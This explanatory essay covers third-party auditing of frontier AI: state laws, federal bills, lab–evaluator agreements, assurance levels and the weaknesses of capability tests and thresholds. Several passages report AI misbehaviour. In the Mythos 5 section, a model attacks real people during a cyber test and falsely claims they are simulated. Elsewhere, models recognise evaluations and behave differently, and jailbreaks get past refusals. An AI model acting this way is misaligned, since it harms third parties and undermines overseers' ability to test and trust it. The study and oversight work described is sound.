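Virginia has so far only ordered a study. Its HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with some form of state recognition that would assess AI systems. *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) requires the commission to examine existing standards, how people judge whether safeguards work, what other states do and the cost, and sets the study's budget at 25,000 dollars. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also address whether the state could license IVOs and which agency would run the scheme. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

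California went further on 9 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Newsom had vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024. This time he referred to concerns that recent incidents had raised, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency has to consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, advise the agency on standards. Designated IVOs report every year on their methods and funding.

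News reports such as Stan's describe IVOs as bodies that can test frontier models before release. The law allows this but explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO, or undergo an audit, as a condition of developing or deploying a model in California. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit against an identified standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Apart from customers' demands, its value as evidence is the main reason for a developer to pay for an audit.

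An earlier draft would have given the state a larger role. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, with minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced ones for systems that went substantially beyond it. The final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. It is close to what conformity assessment calls accreditation, because the state judges the assessor and leaves most of the choice of test to others.

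AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. In each report, auditors must state what they did not examine and any important gaps in access. The final law dropped an earlier version's ban on auditors taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit.

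Under these rules, Risø's engineers could not have approved a turbine whose parts they had helped to redesign. Licensed accountants, however, can meet the independence requirements by following their own profession's standards, which suggests that legislators expected accounting firms to enter the market.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor but does not keep a list of qualified auditors. California will vet and register auditors, but neither of its new laws requires frontier developers to hire one.

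### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

The bills differ mainly in how early the government could step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Of these bills, it comes closest to the Danish rule that nobody may install a turbine without a certificate. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable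 for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

The table sets these proposals beside the rules that already exist.

| Instrument | What assessors examine | Against what | Who assesses | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Models with systemic risk | The developer's own risk levels, within the code | Developer and external evaluators; the Commission can do its own evaluation | No approval before release, but the Commission can act afterwards |
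| CAISI agreements | National security capabilities | No stated pass mark | CAISI and other agencies | No |
| Executive order 14409 | Cyber capabilities | A classified benchmark | National security agencies | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance | The act and the developer's framework | An auditor the developer hires | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | Not decided | Not decided | No |
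| California SB 813 | Would-be IVOs | State criteria, due by 2028 | The state agency | No |
| California AB 1405 | Companies' controls, in covered audits | Recognised standards, where they exist | Registered auditors, from 2029 | No |
| White House accord | Developers' safeguards | Not defined | Outside assessors, not defined | Only the developer |
| Federal bills | Advanced models | Evaluations still to come | A new federal regulator | Yes, if Congress passes one |

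### The assessors' access, publications and money

While legislators were writing these rules, the companies made their own arrangements with outside assessors. *An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

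OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is much better access than evaluators had a year before, and probably as much as any of them could expect without a law. But METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator with statutory powers. The right to redact is also harder to judge from outside than a veto would be, since readers cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or something embarrassing. The Illinois rule that a developer must describe and justify its redactions would help.

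Funding causes a different problem. METR has said it takes no money from the frontier companies, which is stricter than the Illinois act requires. In 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Stan, the inquiry used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

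An investigator cannot profit from free credits as an auditor profits from a fee. But few nonprofits could easily spend 400,000 dollars on computing for one inquiry, so a company that supplies the computing for an investigation of itself can in principle limit how far the investigation goes. A separate, speculative concern is that models in one family may tend to overlook or excuse the same behaviour, so an investigator who relies on one of them to search the records may miss part of what happened. Stan does not report any such failure.

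Some outside assessors also have personal ties to AI companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies, and critics have singled out some of them for links to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with AI risk.

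AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. This is a fair point, since someone who has never worked with such a model is unlikely to know where to look. The alternatives that Curi lists have their own problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but some people think their rivalry makes this unlikely. Businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, says that many evaluations leave out measures such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its answers vary.

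AB 1405 addresses some of these ties without excluding people who have the right experience. If METR were doing a covered AI audit of Anthropic, it could employ the former Anthropic researcher but for a year could not have them audit work they had been responsible for. California's rules would not apply to METR's current work unless it counted as an audit of compliance with state law.

### Four levels of assurance

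An assessor with six people working inside a company can support stronger claims than one who has only sent its model a few thousand questions over the internet, but their reports may look much the same to a customer. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4.

The assurance level describes how much confidence readers can have in the auditor's conclusion, so an audit could reach a high level of assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The level depends mainly on the auditor's time and access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs, while white-box access includes the model's weights and internal workings. Gray-box access is in between.

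| Level | Length | Typical access | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters off; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
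| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; any document or decision | Several million a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of hardware and sites; several separate audit teams | Several million a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. The dates they gave in January 2026 for the top two levels also assumed that large investments would begin soon.

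At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. They might report that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This kind of audit can catch obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and dangerous abilities that show up in ordinary tests. It cannot detect deliberate concealment, or abilities that take unusual skill to bring out.

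At AAL-2, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, remove the safeguards to examine them, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. This should reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditors still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they drop most of that trust. All of the company's activities are in scope, the auditors follow major decisions as they happen, and somebody other than the company pays. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company tries hard to cheat, as a country might under an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

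The reason for auditing whole companies is that a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the risk. A company may have a well-behaved public model and a more dangerous one that only its staff use. It may switch on a new tool or relax a filter the week after the audit. Its public product may be secure while the servers that store the model's weights are not, and a thief who steals the weights gets the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. A turbine type certificate lasts up to five years, but few would expect a finding about an AI service to stay valid that long.

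They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want a nonprofit body that could discipline auditors or withdraw their accreditation, with the government approving its standards.

The executive order's 30 days would be long enough for a quick AAL-1 assessment but not for AAL-2. The Illinois act does not name a level. Its provision for "all materials reasonably necessary" could support AAL-2, but a quick review of documents might also satisfy the act. An AAL-2 audit could also cost more than the largest fine for a first missed audit. The credits alone for METR's Hugging Face inquiry cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect for an entire AAL-1 engagement.

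The framework's lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Other authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to get more work if auditing spreads, and one is from UL Solutions, whose group already certifies wind turbines. Their interest in auditing does not make the levels wrong, and few other people know enough about the subject to have written them. But the framework's estimates of when the higher levels will be feasible need an independent check.

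### Did California move too early?

The main objection to the California laws is that they regulate a profession before anyone has agreed what its members should do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would set Californian rules for auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing. Companies could then face different rules in different places, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She said there were no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing.

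At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that backed the bills, replied that business would not work without audited financial statements. Ellerveld called AB 1405 "a good first step". The group's article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that lawmakers already have something to build on. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023, and states are using it as a baseline. OpenAI also supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

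Bennett is right that the standards are missing. AB 1405 itself requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a review by a group that generally favours outside scrutiny, describes effective assessment as an open technical problem and notes how hard it is to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. (Whether today's tests measure safety at all is a larger question.)

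But much of AB 1405 does not depend on technical standards. An agency does not need to know how to measure a model's safety to establish that an auditor designed the system it is auditing, or was negotiating for a job with the company. The duty to list what the auditor could not examine is useful because methods are immature. The objection is much stronger against SB 813, under which the agency has to decide who has shown expertise in assessing AI risk. That is hard without some idea of which methods work, and the applicants propose the methods. The law requires the agency to state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but customers may still take a state designation as proof of quality.

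Financial auditing is a weaker precedent for the supporters than it seems. The Transparency Coalition cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's books, as evidence that auditors have a strong reason to be honest because fraud can destroy them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. A specialist AI auditor would be in that position from the beginning, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit. AI auditors also mostly lack detailed rules like those that accountants at Enron had to apply.

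The laws partly address the worry about conflicting rules. Under SB 813, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and accept audits that companies have commissioned for similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, if one is enacted. The delays until 2028 and 2029 also leave some time for standards to develop. Waiting longer would have had a drawback, because the Illinois audit requirement begins a year before California's registry has to open.

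## Why frontier AI has no settled measure of safety

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. A certifier would have to go further and show that a model is safe enough by a measure its developer did not choose. Wind engineers could agree on physical quantities such as the bending moment at a blade root. AI testers also produce many figures, but they disagree about what those figures mean outside the test.

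A certifier would need to know about a model's capabilities, its tendencies and its safeguards. A capability is something the model can do when a competent person directs it and no safeguards restrict it, such as breaking into a company's network. A tendency is something the model does without being asked, such as lying about having finished a task. Safeguards include training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users' accounts.

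If a model cannot break into a well-defended network, it hardly matters for that danger whether its safeguards can be bypassed. Once it can, the case for releasing it rests on its safeguards and tendencies. Tendencies are especially hard to measure because testers have to work out what the model will do, not just what it can do. *Investigating models for misalignment*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests for misaligned behaviour as "still nascent".

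### Zero Energy and the short life of a pass mark

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Testers switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse, give it a starting point and a goal, and record whether it reaches the goal. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

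AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest was Zero Energy, which UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tried three OpenAI models on it:

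| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

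The result is limited because nobody was defending the network during the attacks and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Still, 12 successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this set-up. If the true success rate were below 78 per cent, the models would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Suppose a regulator had decided in April that a model was acceptable if it could not break into a hardened network unaided, and had commissioned Zero Energy as the test. The range would have taken until about the autumn to build. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have passed, and its next two successors would have failed by breaking in on every completed run. The test would have worked once, by separating the models that could break in from the one that could not. But it could have ranked the two that succeeded only by time and cost, and if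 later models also beat it every time, it will stop separating models. The regulator would then need another range, with no assurance that it would stay useful for longer than the five months it took to build. The IEC's design standard for turbines went between four and fourteen years between editions, partly because the wind does not get stronger when turbines improve.

### Whether a test measures what it names

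Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test called "network attack" has construct validity if models that score higher on it are better at attacking networks that people care about.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment of the model's hacking ability, shows how a test can detect an improvement but badly understate its size. On short individual tasks in network attack simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100 per cent. Judged only by those figures, the two models look nearly equal. On the longer Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing and GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished. The short tasks were too easy to show the difference, and they probably left out skills that a long attack needs, such as forming a hypothesis about an unfamiliar network and repairing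 a tool that fails. AISI said it had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

Irregular's scores also differed between skills. In evasion (avoiding detection), GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and its predecessor 51. If a certifier had averaged the scores, the result would not have described performance in any one skill.

Test scores can also mislead when a model has already seen the test material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also tested it on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, where it scored 39.0 per cent. The model may have learned about the older flaws during training, in which case the 100 per cent partly measured memory. The newer flaws may also be harder. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but a tester could investigate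 by comparing the model's results on old and new flaws of similar difficulty.

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any single one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on one scale, which is convenient for following progress over time. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-6 Astra topped the index at 166 and led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Safety depends on particular abilities, and a model that ranks third overall could be the best at finding flaws in power stations, so a general index is of limited use to a certifier.

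### How hard the testers try

A turbine passes a test by doing something desirable, such as stopping, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring when the AI model fails at the task. A lazy or underfunded tester is therefore more likely than a thorough one to report that a model is safe.

The Zero Energy times show how large this effect can be. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half its successes as failures. With a 15-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least half its runs. Neither limit would have seemed unreasonable in advance, since the older model had solved nothing.

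Testers also choose the tools around the model, often called scaffolding: the software that lets it run commands, keep notes, try again and check its own work. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on what current models can do, illustrates the range. It discusses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. The essay puts one such figure, for 80 per cent reliability, at a bit below two hours. Yet on tasks where checking an answer is easy and cheap, models could often do work that would take the best human experts many months. That required somewhat custom scaffolding and a great deal of computing, though still much less than the cost of the people. (Models have improved quickly, so the two-hour figure is probably out of date.)

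A certifier who reported either figure as the model's ability would mislead a customer. The essay also notes that as models finish the easier tasks, the time horizon depends more on which tasks testers put in the set. METR, which developed the measure, seems to agree. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

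Testers can usually establish only a lower limit on what a model can do. A successful break-in shows that the model can break into that network, but a failed attempt may mean only that nobody has found the right way to ask. Irregular, for example, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI later saw the same model succeed in every completed run against a network that AISI had hardened. The targets were different, so both findings may be correct, but a certificate based on Irregular's finding would have looked unreliable by December.

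### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a turbine, a language model can often detect from the details of a task that it is probably being tested, and it may then behave differently.

Anthropic examines this from inside the model. For each transcript of an automated behavioural test, an investigator with interpretability tools (which read a model's internal states) looks for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that this belief connects to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was:

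- 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5
- 35 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1
- 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5
- 43 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2

A simple model shows why the increase matters. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate b when it does not. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the rate that testers measure is

measured rate = b × (1 − a)

If b is 3.5 per cent and we treat Anthropic's shares as values of a (they are not quite that), testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.4 per cent at a share of 32 per cent and 2.0 per cent at 43 per cent. They would report that misbehaviour had fallen by a sixth, although the model behaved exactly as before whenever it thought the situation was real.

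A tester who knew both a and the effect of recognition could correct for this. cheema complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. The complaint is reasonable, though Anthropic at least measures recognition and says that it lowers confidence in the results. Anthropic also asks its models to behave the same whether or not they think somebody is testing them. If that worked, recognition would no longer distort the results.

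A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it has not noticed. AISI had earlier tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. One of them, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, remarked less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, but both could tell tests from real use.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it said

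Models also do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as they do on the ranges, and had deliberately left internet access on.

Some models acted outside the simulation during UK AISI's cyber tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If both counts cover the same runs, the other six models took such actions in one of their 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5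 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody came to harm.

AISI then replayed the scenario in a simulation so that the model could do no damage. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers watched what the model did in the replay, read its reasoning, and also asked it about the scope of its task, which let them compare its conduct with its answers.

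In the replays, Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

This mismatch makes the model's excuse hard to accept. If it had really believed the people were simulated, it should not have said that attacking them would harm real people. The belief may have been a justification for something the model was going to do anyway, but a direct question may also have led it to consider harm it had ignored during the task.

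This is a problem for certification, because the easiest way to learn about a model's tendencies is to describe a situation and ask what it would do. Mythos 5 would have done well on such questions. Its answers showed that it could recognise the harm, but they did not predict how it would act. Järviniemi and colleagues add that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept them. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

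The replay also included newer Claude models, which attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the training explanation. Counting attacks in the same replay can't settle the disagreement, because either explanation would mean fewer attacks. Researchers could instead suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness and see whether the attacks return, or compare how it behaves in tests and in ordinary work. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less strongly, so the problem isn't limited to one Claude model.

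### From the test to ordinary use

Even a thorough test, conducted honestly, covers a small part of the situations a model will face in use. Tests can overstate risk. AISI's results for Zero Energy, for example, do not reflect public use, where safeguards are on and a real company might notice the attack. Tests can also understate risk, because a model in use runs for longer, connects to more systems and is exposed to people who want to misuse it.

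Rare events are a further difficulty. If testers see no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

3 / n

so to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 100,000 they would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. A widely used model might carry out ten million tasks a day, and at that rate it would still misbehave a hundred times daily. Nobody runs 300,000 copies of a test that takes 15 hours. Testers instead look for situations that provoke bad behaviour, which finds faults sooner but cannot provide a rate, because nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use.

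Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting the model work more widely as an agent inside the company. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviours emerged only in later, monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked computers were hard to test in 24 hours. The article concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary, but that control should depend more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring its use, handling incidents and renewing its authorisation. A single certificate issued before release would provide only part of this.

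### Training compute as a legal yardstick

Because tests of behaviour are so uncertain, legislators have based thresholds on training compute, which is easier to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and Illinois's is 10²⁶. A developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, so a law can apply before anyone has tested the model. Developers would also find it hard to lower the figure by getting a model to behave well in a test.

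The compute yardstick assumes that more capable models take more operations to train. In December, Anthropic's Kaplan said that most Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which weakens that assumption. He attributes this to better algorithms. For the Illinois act, it matters whether his figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, the first stage of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that it does. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶. The act may therefore still cover Anthropic through those models, while missing others that were at the frontier when they came out.

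The threshold also becomes less strict every year. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then a capability that needed C₀ operations needs

C = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. The table shows how long it takes for a capability that once needed 10²⁶ operations to need only 10²⁵, for three estimates of g from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

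| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Earlier study of 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.1 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end, models of 2023–2025 | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 7 months |

MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI development, measured how quickly other models caught up with an existing capability. Catching up is easier than reaching it first, because developers can learn from published methods and the outputs of stronger models, so the high figures probably overstate progress at the frontier. Even at a factor of three, a fixed threshold would stop corresponding to the same level of ability within two or three years, and legislators would have to lower it regularly. A lower threshold would also cover more small developers whose models pose little risk.

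Compute has another use that Kaplan's statement does not undermine. Inspectors may be able to check how a company divides its computing between research, customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that additional measures could limit the error of such an audit to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to cheat. They consider their simpler method too weak to do this. The audit could show whether a developer had slowed down, but not whether its model was safe.

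### Pretraining loss as an alternative

OpenAI has proposed measuring the trained model instead of the computing that went into it. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next token (a word or part of one) the probability p, the loss over N tokens is

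L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

and the same quantity expressed as perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity.

Anyone who runs the same model on the same text will get the same loss, apart from rounding. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better measure than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency are a large part of progress.

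But loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's figures, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. These comparisons are imperfect, since the companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different test settings, but they still show that a limit on loss alone would miss a large source of capability. Kaplan also warns that developers facing such a limit might rely more on reinforcement learning, which could bring its own alignment risks.

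The measures may also be diverging. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capabilities. Researchers have not agreed whether the loss matters less than it did or the capability tests are missing something.

### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking is one of the more specific. OpenAI says a model reaches this threshold if it can, without human help, find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

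OpenAI's threshold is much closer to what a certifier cares about than a count of operations, but the words "many", "hardened" and "real-world" are hard to apply. No tester can legally try a model on real power stations, so AISI used one simulated network, and said that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Competent assessors could disagree about whether one simulated network is enough, and the threshold's wording would not settle the question. OpenAI earlier dealt with the uncertainty by saying that it could not rule out the Critical level for its then unreleased Astra model. This rule is cautious because doubt leads to stricter treatment, but it works only if the developer, which also wrote the threshold, is honest about its doubts.

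OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and launched it anyway. Reaching the threshold leads to more safeguards, so whether the model is safe to use now depends on how well the safeguards hold. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the meaning of 91.5 per cent depends on what an attacker can do next. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker who made ten attempts would get through with a probability of

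1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

In practice the attempts are not independent. A prompt that fails once will often fail again, and OpenAI's monitoring may close the account after a few tries. But a skilled attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier periods of testing, which guards against old ones coming back but can't reveal undiscovered ones. The refusal rate is therefore good for comparing two models on the same set of attacks, but it is a poor guide to how often real attackers will succeed.

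### ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations can already get accredited certificates for AI under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that doesn't depend on measuring how safe a model is. Published in December 2023, it sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation has to adopt a policy, give people responsibility for it, assess the risks and the effects of its AI systems on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that it does these things. Anthropic obtained a certificate from the auditor Schellman in January 2025.

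An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like an ISO 9001 certificate, covers the company and not its products. The company also decides which activities the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept. Two developers with equally good paperwork could hold the same certificate even if only one of them had a model that attacked strangers' software. A customer who sees "ISO certified" on a website may not realise that the certificate does not cover the model.

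ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful than that criticism suggests, because many failures are failures of management. AISI's incident required both a model that was willing to attack real people and an internet connection, which AISI used to leave on as standard practice. A good auditor might have asked why the tests needed the connection. The engineer's decision to switch off a cut-out at Havøygavlen was also a failure of management. The standard can make such mistakes less likely, but the safety of the model has to be established in some other way.

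### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one. For AI, researchers at AISI and elsewhere published a template in 2024 for a case that rests on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks. Simplified, its argument runs like this:

1. A model can seriously help attackers only if it has certain abilities.
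2. If the model had those abilities, it would succeed at certain tests.
3. Competent testers tried hard, and the model failed the tests.
4. So releasing the model would not add much to the risk of cyberattacks.

An argument laid out in steps lets an assessor see exactly where it might break. Someone who doubts step 2 can point to Irregular's short tasks, and someone who doubts step 3 can ask how many hours the testers allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would support step 3, at least for attacks on hardened networks. For GPT-6 Astra, step 3 is false, so its developer would need a different argument, probably that the safeguards stop attackers from using the ability, and the evidence for that is weaker.

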